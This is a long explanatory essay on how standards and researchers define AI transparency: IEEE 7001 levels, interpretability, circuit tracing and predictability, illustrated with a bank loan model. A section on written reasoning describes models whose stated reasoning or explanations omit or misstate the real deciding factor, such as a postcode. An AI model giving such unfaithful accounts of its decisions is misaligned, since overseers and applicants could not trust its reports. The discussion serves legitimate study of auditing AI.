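IEEE 7001 sets thresholds. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* announced the final version, IEEE 7001-2021, as a way for designers and operators to measure transparency during development. Winfield and colleagues, who described the draft, intended the standard to cover robot toys, driverless cars, chatbots and loan recommendation systems, among others.

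The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of abstraction meaningful to the recipient.

To count as honest here, information must be true as well as free of deception. In an earlier example, the bank's letter gave low income as the reason for a refusal, when the network's decision had depended on the applicant's postcode. The staff who wrote the letter may have believed it because a faulty explanation tool gave them the wrong reason. They would not be lying, but the letter would still fail the definition because it is false.

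The causal condition rules out true statements that don't explain the decision. A notice that "a computer assessed your application" is true and easy to understand, but it gives the applicant almost no idea why the bank refused. A file of the network's weights does contain the causes of every decision, but almost no one can understand it.

Winfield and colleagues included designers as a source of information because an AI system is part of a wider system of people and technology. Records of development decisions and an interactive manual can therefore count towards transparency. At the bank, one such record would be a clear summary of the meeting where the managers chose the network.

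### Five groups and a scale from 0 to 5

The standard distinguishes five groups of stakeholders, with different needs and different requirements:

- **Users** need to understand what a system is doing and why, without any technical training. The requirements start with a manual and go up to a system that answers questions.
- **The general public and bystanders** need to recognise an autonomous system when they meet one. It should first identify itself as a machine, and then provide warnings and information about the data it collects.
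- **Safety certifiers** need evidence that the makers built the system correctly and that it suits its purpose. They start with documentation and may eventually need source code, details of the training data and everything required to repeat the tests.
- **Accident investigators** need a record of what happened before an accident, ideally including the system's internal decisions.
- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** need to interpret what investigators find, and may want evidence about how the company manages quality and ethical risks.

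Each group has its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5, the maximum achievable. For each level, an assessor decides yes or no whether the required property is "demonstrably present". Level 1 is roughly what a well-designed system in 2021 already offered or could easily add, while some of the higher levels depended on research that was still under way. The working group chose requirements that would stretch designers rather than describe what they were already doing.

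For most groups, including accident investigators, the levels are cumulative, so a system can't reach level 3 without meeting levels 1 and 2. An investigator score is the highest level for which the measures for it and all lower levels are present. For users, the levels are independent, so a user score lists every level whose measure is present.

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with nothing but a decent manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues say that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading and that a company should report the levels for each group, with evidence. They also recommend an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a system needs. In one of their examples, a fictional maker of hospital cleaning robots decides against logging the reasons for the robot's decisions, because the robot has only a few behaviours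 and does not learn. A bank would have trouble justifying the same choice for a network that learned its rule from past loans.

Some levels don't fit the definition well. A robot that announces "I am a robot" reaches level 1 for the public, even though this explains little about the causes of its behaviour. For lawyers, a certificate that the manufacturer has a quality management system can satisfy level 1. These requirements are sensible, but they imply a broader idea of transparency than the definition does.

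### The bank's score

We need a few more details to score the bank's network. Applicants apply online, so they count as users. The bank publishes a guide to how the network treats different kinds of application, and an online calculator lets people enter different incomes or debts and see what the network would decide. Every refused applicant receives the same sentence: "You did not meet our lending criteria."

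The bank keeps each application and records every input, staff command and output with the date and time. Its log uses the supplier's own format and contains no reasons for decisions, though staff have a good tool for displaying it. The requirements below come from Winfield and colleagues' shortened version for robots, so applying them to a loan system takes some interpretation.

| Level | Requirement for users | Met? | Requirement for investigators | Met? |
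|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual describing behaviour in different circumstances | Yes | Recording of the situation around an incident | Yes |
| 2 | Manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | No | Time-stamped log of inputs, commands and outputs | Yes |
| 3 | Answers "why did you just do that?" | No | Log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions | No |
| 4 | Answers "what would you do if …?" | Yes | Log that also includes reasons for those decisions | No |
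| 5 | Not defined | n/a | Tools for visualising the log | Yes, but doesn't count |

The bank scores 1 and 4 for users and 2 for investigators. Advertising only the 4 would mislead people, because the bank can't tell a refused applicant why the network refused the application. The investigator score understates the bank's transparency, because its display tool earns no credit until the bank changes its log format and finds a way to record reasons.

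The scorecard would make that last step much easier. Its log could list the points an applicant gained or lost for each fact, and those points would be the actual reasons for the decision. The network's log could include the output of an explanation tool, but an investigator would have to decide whether to believe it.

Even yes-or-no tests require judgement. An assessor could reasonably count the bank's calculator as an interactive simulation and award level 2 for users as well. It is also unclear which group some applicants belong to. If a loan officer typed in information from a paper form, the officer would be the user, and the applicant might have to count as a member of the public. The requirements for that group are mostly about recognising machines and knowing what data they collect, so the applicant would then get the least useful information despite having the most at stake.

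### When people ask what a system would do

Some of the information given to people is about how a system will behave in the future. Winfield and colleagues describe a care robot whose user asks, "what would you do if I fell down?" The answer helps the user understand how the robot will behave. They also say that a care robot should be predictable, so that it never frightens a vulnerable person. Even the level 1 manual has to explain what a robot will do in different circumstances.

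A "what would you do if" function therefore adds anticipation of behaviour to the definition, but doesn't make it equivalent to the Jyväskylä definition. A robot that chose at random between calling a nurse and calling a relative could truthfully answer, "I would call one of them, but I don't know which." Such a robot could meet the requirement for users but not the Jyväskylä condition.

The honesty condition makes the connection closer, because someone has to compare the robot's answers with what it does to find out whether they are true. If the robot says it will call a nurse when the user falls but then doesn't, it has given false information. An assessor who only checked that the function existed would miss this.

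In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered both "why" and "what if" functions to be beyond the state of the art in robotics. Chatbots now answer both kinds of question about themselves fluently, but it remains difficult to find out whether their answers are honest.

The bank's calculator avoids some of this difficulty if it runs the same version of the network that makes real decisions, because it then shows what the network would do rather than someone's account of it. But the result could be out of date next week if the bank updates the network or raises its cut-off. The calculator also tests only the facts that the applicant thinks to change, so someone who tries ten different incomes may never discover that moving to another postcode would have been enough.

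### Why start with the recipient?

People need different information about an AI system, which is part of the case for this approach. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) considers what various stakeholders need from an occupational safety perspective. Developers mainly need information about the system itself, while certifiers need all the information. Users need to know the basics of how the application works, its objectives and its known constraints, because these affect whether they can operate it safely. Asking only whether the system is transparent would mean ignoring these differences or averaging them somehow.

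Matching information to recipients also resolves an apparent conflict between the OECD and IEEE. The OECD says that transparency generally doesn't extend to source code, whereas IEEE's higher levels for certifiers may require its disclosure. An applicant has little use for the code, but a certifier who has to repeat the makers' tests may need it. The bank can give the code to the certifier in confidence and a short explanation to the applicant.

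The approach also works for opaque systems. The bank can disclose how it tested its network, where the network fails and who approved it, even though a better letter would not make the network as easy to interpret as a scorecard. These facts are useful even if nobody can interpret the weights. Winfield and colleagues argue that assessing machine-learning systems is useful because it can reveal gaps in their transparency.

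Disclosure is also easier to test than transparency in general. Two assessors checking whether a log contains timestamps will probably agree. They can do this before the system exists, because a company can use the standard to specify what it will build. If the bank had required a standard log format when it bought the network, its investigator score would already be 3, assuming the log included high-level decisions.

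This advantage applies best to the simplest requirements. Winfield and colleagues admit that the working group struggled to decide whether a log was enough or whether people also needed an explanation of it. An explanation generated by the system adds an interpretation, which can introduce bias or mistakes. They also cite research in which explanation features made people overconfident in a model. A loan officer who used to question strange decisions might stop once each one comes with a neat explanation.

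### Seeing without understanding

In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) object more broadly that transparency can favour seeing over understanding, one of ten limitations they list to its use in holding algorithms to account. People don't necessarily understand a complex system after looking inside it. They may have to interact with it and observe how it behaves in its surroundings. At the bank, an expert could examine every weight in the system and learn less than a loan officer who had tested it with a few hundred realistic applications.

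IEEE 7001 addresses part of this criticism well. It requires a disclosure to be meaningful to its recipient, so access to the weights does not count as transparency for applicants. Its higher user levels also encourage the kind of interaction that Ananny and Crawford recommend, through simulations and answers to hypothetical questions.

The reply is less convincing about the tests. An assessor checks that a manual or function is present, which doesn't show that anyone understands it. Winfield and colleagues mention that the draft recommends following a separate standard for writing instructions, which should help. A more direct test would show 100 refused applicants their letters and ask what would have changed the decision. If only 35 answered correctly, the bank's explanation would not have been meaningful to most of the applicants.

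Another limitation Ananny and Crawford identify is that transparency achieves little if the people who receive the information lack the power to make anyone act on it. An applicant may understand perfectly that the network penalised their postcode and still be unable to get a loan. The OECD partly addresses this by asking for information that helps people challenge a decision, but somebody at the bank has to hear the challenge and have the authority to reverse the refusal. The EU's experts put this kind of redress under accountability, which seems right, because even complete and well-explained information cannot provide it.

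Ananny and Crawford also think that looking inside one system at a time is too narrow, and that people should look across the whole arrangement of technology and humans around it. Suppose the bank advertises its loans only in wealthy areas. People elsewhere rarely apply, so the network rarely refuses them, and even a perfect disclosure about the network would not reveal the problem. IEEE's definition allows for information from designers, but its scores still describe one system. ISO's definition of a transparent organisation would be more useful here, because the bank chose where to advertise.

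### Several properties under one name

Steimers and Schneider, who work at a German institute for occupational safety, object that people often use "transparency" to cover traceability, explainability and reproducibility, and they insist on keeping these concepts separate. They define transparency much as ISO does, as the degree to which appropriate information about a system reaches relevant stakeholders. They define explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand.

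The bank could have almost any combination of these properties. It might trace every refusal to a particular version of the network and still be unable to explain any of them. It might reproduce a decision exactly by running the same application through the same network, without telling anyone outside the bank. It might also partly explain a decision without access to the weights, by using a tool that changes one input at a time to see how the result changes. Steimers and Schneider use such methods to question the common belief that a system must be transparent to be explainable.

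Their complaint applies to some definitions more than others. The EU's experts listed traceability and explainability as separate elements of transparency, and they put reproducibility under technical robustness. A company that reports on each element separately isn't confusing them, but one that says only that its system is transparent can mislead people. The bank, for example, could call its network transparent because it has excellent records, and an applicant could take this to mean that the bank will explain its decisions.

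IEEE groups the concepts differently again. Winfield and colleagues treat explainability as a subset of transparency and define it as the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making. Under that definition, the bank's input-changing tool might not make the network explainable, because the tool gives no access to the internal state. Steimers and Schneider could accept the tool if it identified the important factors correctly.

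Steimers and Schneider do not fully keep to their own distinction between transparency and explainability, because they rate both together on one scale with four categories: explainable, articulable, comprehensible and black box. The top category is for systems that provide clear and coherent explanations, and the bottom one is for systems about which no information is available. If the bank published everything it knew about its network but could not explain any of its refusals, the network would be highly transparent by their definition. Yet it would fit neither the top category, because it gives no explanations, nor the bottom one, because plenty of information about it is available.

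## Transparency as a mechanism that people can understand

Many machine-learning researchers take transparency to mean that people understand the mechanism, so they would call the bank's neural network opaque however much the bank published about it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complains that researchers often call a model interpretable without defining the term, and distinguishes three levels at which a person might understand a model.

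### Lipton's three levels

The scorecard that the bank turned down makes a good test case, but it needs some numbers. Suppose it works like this:

score = 300 + 4*i* − 5*d* − 40*m*

Here *i* is the applicant's yearly income in thousands, *d* is their debt in thousands, and *m* is the number of payments they missed in the past two years. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 400. An applicant who earns 45,000, owes 14,000 and missed one payment scores 300 + 180 − 70 − 40 = 370, so the bank refuses them.

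A model is *simulatable* if a person with an input and the model's parameters can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The refused applicant can do this by hand. They can also work out that they would have scored 410 without the missed payment, or 400 if they had paid off 6,000 of debt before applying.

A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the scorecard, each missed payment lowers the score by 40 points. Lipton warns that these explanations can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

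*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method. If the bank fitted its points to past loans with a standard linear method, statisticians can prove that training leads to a single solution. A second team with the same data should then get the same points.

The network does much worse. If it has 50,000 weights and a person needs ten seconds to do the arithmetic for each, working through one application would take about 139 hours. At the same speed, calculating a single word from a language model with 100 billion weights would take more than 30,000 years. The network's inputs are still readable, but the thousands of values it calculates between input and output have no obvious meaning. Lipton wrote in 2016 that researchers could not guarantee in advance that deep learning's training methods would work on a new problem.

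A model's size can affect its transparency more than its type does. Lipton argues that linear models, lists of rules and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a very large one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, most applicants could not understand a scorecard with 3,000 inputs.

Later work has changed the three levels while keeping their names. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests them, so any simulatable model must also have the other two properties. That doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions, since someone could simulate a five-weight network by hand even if its training method had no guarantees. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), algorithmic transparency means that the mathematical path from input to output can be examined. The bank's network arguably meets that definition, because every calculation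 can be inspected.

### The rule, the code and the run

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) also divides transparency into three kinds, but starts from the software that scientists use. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule that a program follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program was run on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

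The scorecard's formula gives the applicant functional transparency. But suppose the code rounds income down to the nearest 10,000. An applicant with an income of 45,000, a debt of 14,000 and no missed payments should score 410, but the program gives them 390 and the bank refuses. Nobody could discover the rounding from the formula. Or suppose the code is correct, but a clerk types an income of 4.5 instead of 45 for the first applicant, who then scores 208. Only a record of that run would reveal the mistake.

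Scientists have run into both kinds of problem. Creel describes cosmologists who put the same model into two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. Cosmic rays can flip individual bits in telescopes carried by balloons and corrupt the data, even when the algorithm and code are correct.

Creel's run transparency overlaps with traceability in the record-keeping sense. A bank that stores each application, the version of the network and the details of the machine it ran on knows a lot about every run, but may still lack functional transparency. Even if the network were small enough for developers to trace every unit's response to an application, they wouldn't know what general rule the network had learned.

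Creel also thinks that Lipton's test of simulatability is too weak, because a person could follow one path through a program without understanding the rest. If the bank's software rejects any application without a signature, anyone can follow that path, but doing so doesn't show how the network treats signed applications. Creel seems right, though Lipton also writes about contemplating the entire model at once, so the two may not disagree much.

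### One decision or all of them

*Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) uses "functional transparency" more broadly than Creel does, for anything about a system's inner workings. Walmsley contrasts it with outward transparency, which covers why the makers built the system, what it can do and whether users know they are dealing with a machine. Developers can achieve outward transparency mostly by being honest, but honesty may not be enough for functional transparency.

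Within functional transparency, Walmsley separates explanations of a single decision ("token") from explanations of the system in general ("type"). For example, COMPAS uses prisoners' answers to 137 questions to score how likely they are to reoffend. A prisoner might ask why they received a score of 80% (token), or how the tool weighs answers about family against answers about education (type). The bank can answer both kinds of question from its scorecard's formula. If it uses the network, it might be able to explain one refusal, perhaps because the applicant's debts were enormous, and still have no general account of how the network scores people.

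*Varieties of Transparency*, by Andrada, Clowes and Smart, broadens what people might want to know about an AI system. It includes information about algorithms and training data, but also material facts, such as the energy a system uses and the working conditions of the people who make its hardware. It also includes hidden effects on users, such as people becoming worse at finding their own way because they rely on navigation apps. Someone could understand every weight in the bank's network without knowing whether loan officers were losing their own judgement by relying on it.

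Andrada and colleagues add that a system may be transparent in principle but not in practice. A mind greater than a human one might easily follow the network's calculations, but that doesn't help the applicant.

### "Transparency or traceability" in a German catalogue

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, uses "transparency or traceability" to mean that people can fully or partly understand how an AI application works and reaches its decisions. This seems at first to merge the ideas of mechanism and record, because elsewhere traceability usually means following records.

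The English version of the Fraunhofer IAIS (2021) catalogue translates two different German nouns as "traceability". The first, in the phrase "Transparenz oder Nachvollziehbarkeit", comes from *nachvollziehen*, which means to follow or reconstruct something in one's mind, as a reader follows an argument. Samek and Schmid (2025) use the related adjective in *Nachvollziehbare KI* when they write that people often struggle to follow how complex AI systems reach their results. The second noun, *Nachverfolgbarkeit*, means the ability to track something, and the original catalogue lists it separately, alongside reproducibility.

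The phrase is therefore poor evidence that keeping records amounts to transparency. The catalogue does place records under transparency, but in a separate risk area called auditability, which covers whether developers have documented their work and what the system does in operation.

The same translation affects a passage about predictability. Poretschkin and colleagues say that experts in safety-critical settings do not need to be able to predict every output, but that a system's general behaviour must be explainable, traceable and documented. "Traceable" here translates *nachvollziehbar*, so the catalogue requires general understanding and permits some unpredicted outputs, which a strict reading of the Jyväskylä condition would rule out.

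### Tracing a computation inside a language model

Researchers can now recover part of the mechanism of some large networks. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method developed at Anthropic for drawing the steps by which a language model arrives at its next token, which is a word or part of a word. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph, and they build it in four stages:

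1. **Replace the neurons.** A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The team therefore trains a substitute for the model's layers of neurons, built from "features" that more often match one recognisable concept. Training pushes the substitute to reproduce the layers' outputs while using few features at a time. Of up to 10 million features in the substitute for an 18-layer model, only about a hundred are active at each token.
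2. **Fit the substitute to one prompt.** The team fixes the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and adds correction terms so that the substitute's output exactly matches the original's.
3. **Draw the arrows.** Each arrow's strength is the activity of the feature it starts from multiplied by the weight connecting the two features. A feature with an activity of 2 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 1. Adding up the arrows that reach a feature gives its total input.
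4. **Prune.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm keeps the ones that most affect the output.

In one example, the prompt contains the name of an invented organization and the start of its acronym, "National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" leads to features that promote its first letter, and these lead to a feature for saying "DAG". Tracing an output through the model in this way is a different task from tracing it to the training data.

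The team also checked whether the graph describes the original model by strengthening or suppressing a feature in it and seeing whether the other features and the output changed as the graph implies. The results were generally consistent with the graph, with some deviations.

It is harder to say how much of a model's behaviour these graphs explain. Without the corrections for a particular prompt, the best substitute for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test excluded the easiest tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of a graph's nodes and reduces the behaviour it explains by 20%, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Neither the 50% nor the 20% measures the share of outputs that a person could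 understand from a graph.

The correction terms make the output match, but the graph doesn't explain where they come from. Because the team fixes the attention patterns, a graph also can't explain why information moved from one word to another, only what information moved. For example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly through attention.

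In Walmsley's terms, a graph offers token transparency, since it covers one output on one prompt. The team also tried to interpret the substitute's weights across all prompts. This worked for adding small numbers, but the weights were often harder to interpret than the graphs.

Other groups have taken up the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces software for drawing the graphs for popular open-weight models, and says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, and compare the work to biology because nobody designed the mechanisms they study. Researchers have also trained language models with most of their weights set to zero, which makes the circuits easier to interpret but reduces the models' capacity.

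### Written reasoning as a record of a decision

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it seems a much easier way to learn why they decided something. If the bank used such a model to assess applications, it could file the reasoning with each decision. Unlike an attribution graph, the reasoning would be something anyone could read.

Lipton raised the main difficulty in 2016 when discussing an earlier kind of system, in which one model chose moves in a game and a second learned to explain them by imitating explanations from human players. Because training rewarded the second model for resembling those explanations, it could produce plausible accounts that didn't match how the first model had decided. Lipton notes that people do this too, for example when a college attributes its admissions decisions to "leadership" but the real reason is race or gender.

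Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is better evidence of how it reached that answer than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses the reasoning to produce the answer. But the reasoning can still leave out a factor that mattered. Experimenters can test for this by changing one factor and comparing both the answers and the reasoning. For example, a bank might submit 200 applications twice, changing only the postcode. If 40 decisions changed and the reasoning mentioned the postcode in 12 of those cases, it included the deciding factor 30% of the time. The bank should also submit some applications twice without changing anything, because a model that picks its words partly at random may give different decisions on identical applications.

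If the rate were low, the written reasoning would be a misleading record, however complete it was. A high rate would be reassuring about postcodes, but the bank would have to repeat the test for every other factor it was worried about.

### What records and past behaviour can miss

The best argument for understanding a system's mechanism is that the system can have good records and good test results and still be dangerous. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. The model assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients had died less often in the data because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had been keeping them alive.

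Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the prediction would have kept coming true. A perfect record of where the data came from would not have exposed it either, unless someone had thought to ask about asthma. In a model that people can read, a doctor could see that asthma lowers the risk score and object immediately.

The bank could make a similar mistake. Suppose it used to lend to people with a history of missed payments only if a relative guaranteed the loan. Those loans did well, so the network learned to treat missed payments as a good sign. If the bank then stopped asking for guarantors, the network would approve risky applicants because they had missed payments. On the scorecard, a plus sign in front of the 40 would reveal the problem.

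For some systems, there may be little past behaviour to check. Creel mentions physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, whose software keeps about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that the detector registers each second. Some objected to plans to let a neural network choose which collisions to keep, because if it discarded something important, they would have no data left to reveal the mistake.

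Understanding the mechanism has limits too. A doctor has to know how hospitals treat asthma to see that the model's rule is dangerous, and studying the bank's formula won't show anyone that the guarantor policy is about to change.

### Doing without the mechanism

People get by without understanding most of the mechanisms they depend on. Lipton points out that humans have none of the three forms of transparency, yet we accept explanations from colleagues without asking how their brains work. Andrada and colleagues observe that a driver is safer if they can follow a navigation app without thinking about how it works. The Fraunhofer catalogue gives the example of a door that opens by face recognition. If the door wrongly locks someone out, the guard can look at the person's face and has no use for a list of the facial features behind the decision.

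Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that some scientists study language models only through their responses to different prompts, much as behavioural psychologists study people. For the bank, too, testing the network on realistic applications may be more useful than looking inside it.

Walmsley argues that people can also challenge a decision without knowing how the system made it. A judge could treat a COMPAS score as one piece of evidence and let the defendant dispute it, and a bank could have an employee review any refusal that an applicant contests. Requiring full transparency might also defeat the purpose of machine learning, which is often useful because it finds patterns nobody knew about.

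Creel replies that scientists, developers and the public have good reasons to want to understand the mechanism. Some kinds of explanation require knowledge of a system's parts and how they interact. Transparency also makes errors easier to find, particularly when a result can't be checked independently. Transparency doesn't have to be complete. A team that suspects corrupted data needs run transparency, and can seek that without first working out everything its network has learned.

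Walmsley's own discussion also suggests a weakness in relying on challenges. Statistics can reveal discrimination across thousands of decisions, but a single unfair decision is harder to prove, because someone can usually defend it with a plausible argument. If an applicant suspects their postcode counted against them, the bank can point to their debts. The reviewer may be unable to tell who is right without knowing what the network did.

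How much people need to understand the mechanism therefore depends on how soon they can notice and correct a mistake. The guard at the door can do both in a few seconds. The bank may have to wait years for borrowers to default, and by then it will have approved many more loans for the same bad reason.

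## Whether predictability is part of transparency

A bank may not discover its mistakes for years, so it has good reason to want to foresee them. Under the Jyväskylä definition, a system that behaves unpredictably is not fully transparent, however open its makers are about it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had already included predictability in a definition of transparency by 2003.

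### A definition for people who operate machines

Endsley, Bolte and Jones define transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US report mostly about military uses of AI, adopts this definition. It acknowledges other meanings, such as the openness of an organisation or its data, but sets them aside to concentrate on what a person needs to know while overseeing a running system.

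In the committee's account, predictability covers a system's planned actions, their likely consequences, its ability to handle upcoming situations, and the uncertainty in these projections. Slides from a National Academies panel discussion, *Explainable and Transparent AI*, include the question an operator is trying to answer, "do I need to intervene?" An operator who has ten seconds to answer it has little use for a history of the training data.

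The committee therefore distinguishes explainability, which provides the reasons for a past action, from display transparency, which shows what the system is doing in real time. It expects people in fast-moving operations to rely mostly on the display and to study explanations later.

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed a model of what such a display should contain. They wrote it for the US Army Research Laboratory and based it partly on Endsley's earlier theory of how people keep track of a changing situation. It has three levels:

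1. the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions
2. its reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account
3. its projection of the future, including likely consequences, the chance of success and any uncertainty

For an unmanned vehicle looking for threats, the first level might show that it is about to take the river road. The second might show that it chose this road because the main one is blocked. The third might show that the vehicle has a 70% chance of arriving within 20 minutes and that it often misses threats in woodland.

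Chen and colleagues don't think an operator always needs all three levels. In an emergency, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough without the reasoning. Prediction is therefore more important than explanation in some situations, which is nearly the reverse of how machine-learning researchers usually think about transparency.

Experiments give some support to including the third level. The National Academies describe one by Mercado and colleagues, in which operators had to accept an agent's advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Showing operators the agent's reasoning raised correct acceptance by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty then raised correct rejection by another 14% but correct acceptance by only 2%, so it mainly helped operators reject bad advice. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy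 Teaming Effectiveness* also reports that operators performed better as agents became more transparent. But the National Academies committee found that studies differ widely in what they display, so it is still unclear which information helps most.

### Predictability as a requirement of its own

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, treat transparency and predictability as two separate requirements. In their example, a rejected mortgage applicant sues a bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that its algorithm is not given anyone's race. Yet its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree, an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born or once lived in poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use "transparency"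 to mean that people can inspect an algorithm and find causes like this one.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also say that algorithms should be "predictable to those they govern", and compare this to *stare decisis*, the legal principle that judges should follow past decisions. People need to know how a court will treat a contract before they sign it, which is the pair's answer to an engineer who wonders why the law should follow the past when better methods keep arriving. The law doesn't have to produce the best result in every case, as long as it gives people a stable environment in which to plan.

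Loan applicants plan too. Someone might pay off a debt or delay changing jobs because they expect it to help their application. A bank that retrained its network every week might make it slightly more accurate but ruin these plans, even if it published each new version.

The comparison with judges also shows how much predictability can depend on openness. Lawyers can forecast a ruling from precedent because courts publish their decisions. If judges followed precedent but kept their rulings secret, the public couldn't predict their decisions, however consistent they were. *The Ethics of AI in Games* (Melhart, Togelius and colleagues, 2023) leaves this out when it adopts Bostrom and Yudkowsky's list and describes predictability as self-consistent outputs. That description fits the bank's network, even though applicants have no idea what it will decide.

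The standards bodies also separate the terms. ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), discusses AI predictability and AI transparency in separate subclauses under trustworthiness. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of the responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, reproduces the definitions. Predictability is the property of an AI system that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". The committee adapted this definition from a 2019 report on privacy, where the assumptions were about personal data and how a system processes it.

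The definition of predictability requires only that stakeholders can make "reliable assumptions", without specifying how informative these must be. Applicants could reliably assume that the bank's network will give them a score between 0 and 1,000, but this would not help them decide whether to apply. What stakeholders can safely assume also depends on what they know, so the information that ISO wants organisations to disclose for transparency, such as a system's limitations, could make the system more predictable to them. However, ISO defines transparency and predictability in separate entries, so a system can have one property without the other.

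ISO also distinguishes predictability from reliability, which it defines as consistent intended behaviour and results. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) explains the distinction by pointing out that a failure can be predictable.

*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) also keeps the terms apart, defining traceability, interpretability and explainability individually and discussing unpredictability as a separate problem. The paper argues that even "frozen" systems, which no longer change, have this problem, although people often blame it on systems that continue to learn.

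People who build and buy AI systems may not care much whether predictability is classed as part of transparency. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a participant who worked in retail banking said that a trustworthy process goes to plan, can be audited and has "strong traceability". The Jyväskylä definition combines much the same ideas but calls them transparency. The interview paper also discusses an "8 out of 10 correct" problem, similar to the Jyväskylä group's coffee machine example. A system that is usually right is still untrustworthy in practice if nobody can tell which outputs are wrong.

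### A robot's goal and its route

Robotics researchers have had to define these terms precisely enough to implement them in software. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) found that researchers in the field used "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. It sorted the terms by what an observer is trying to work out.

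| Term | What the observer already knows | What the robot's behaviour does |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | The goal | Matches what the observer expected |
| Predictable | The goal and the first moves | Leaves little doubt about the remaining moves |
| Legible, or transparent | The first moves and a list of possible goals | Leaves little doubt about the goal |

Suppose a hospital robot leaves a lift and could be going to the pharmacy, the laboratory or the laundry. If it rolls straight ahead, a nurse may still think all three equally likely, but if it immediately turns towards the pharmacy, its movement is legible because the nurse can infer its destination. Now suppose the nurse already knows it is going to the pharmacy, and two routes there are equally short. Either route would be explicable, but the nurse can't predict which one the robot will take until it makes a turn that rules out the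 other.

A predictable route can also be inexplicable. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot on a grid that avoids the direct path to its goal because its arm might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm finds the detour strange. But the robot can't go backwards, so after its odd first move only one path remains, and the observer can predict the rest.

*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) expresses legibility and predictability as probabilities. Legibility is the probability the observer assigns to the robot's real goal after seeing its first moves. Predictability is the probability the observer assigns to the moves that follow. In the hospital, the legibility of rolling straight ahead is 1/3. The predictability of the route to the pharmacy is 1/2 at first and rises to 1 after the revealing turn.

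These researchers separate transparency from predictability, but their version of transparency still involves anticipating part of what the robot will do. A nurse who infers the robot's destination can anticipate where it will end up, but doesn't know enough about its route to be sure of staying out of its way. The definitions also depend on assumptions about the observer. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, almost all of the related work assumed perfectly rational observers, so a route that is predictable under that assumption might still surprise a tired nurse.

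### A sealed watch and an open chess program

Predictability alone doesn't make a system transparent. The owner of a quartz watch in a sealed case may have no idea how it works, but can predict that it will show ten o'clock an hour after it shows nine. Few people would call the watch transparent. The example is consistent with both Endsley's definition and the Jyväskylä one, because they require more than predictability.

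A system that is completely open but unpredictable is a harder case. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. There are far too many chess positions for its programmers to have stored a good move for each one. Giving the program only moves that they would have chosen wouldn't have helped either, since none of them could have beaten Kasparov. To build a program that played better than they did, they had to give up predicting its individual moves, but they could still justifiably expect that its moves would tend to lead to winning positions.

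If the programmers had also published all of Deep Blue's code, with comments, anyone with enough training could have learned how it evaluated positions and why it preferred one move to another. The program would then be transparent in most of the senses covered so far, but not under the Jyväskylä definition, unless "behaves predictably" means only that it usually wins.

A defender of that definition could reply that the published code does make Deep Blue predictable. If the program involves no randomness, anyone with an equally fast computer could run a copy and see its next move in advance. But that person might still not understand how the program chooses its moves. The bank's scorecard is different because an applicant can do the sums by hand, as Lipton's test of simulatability requires.

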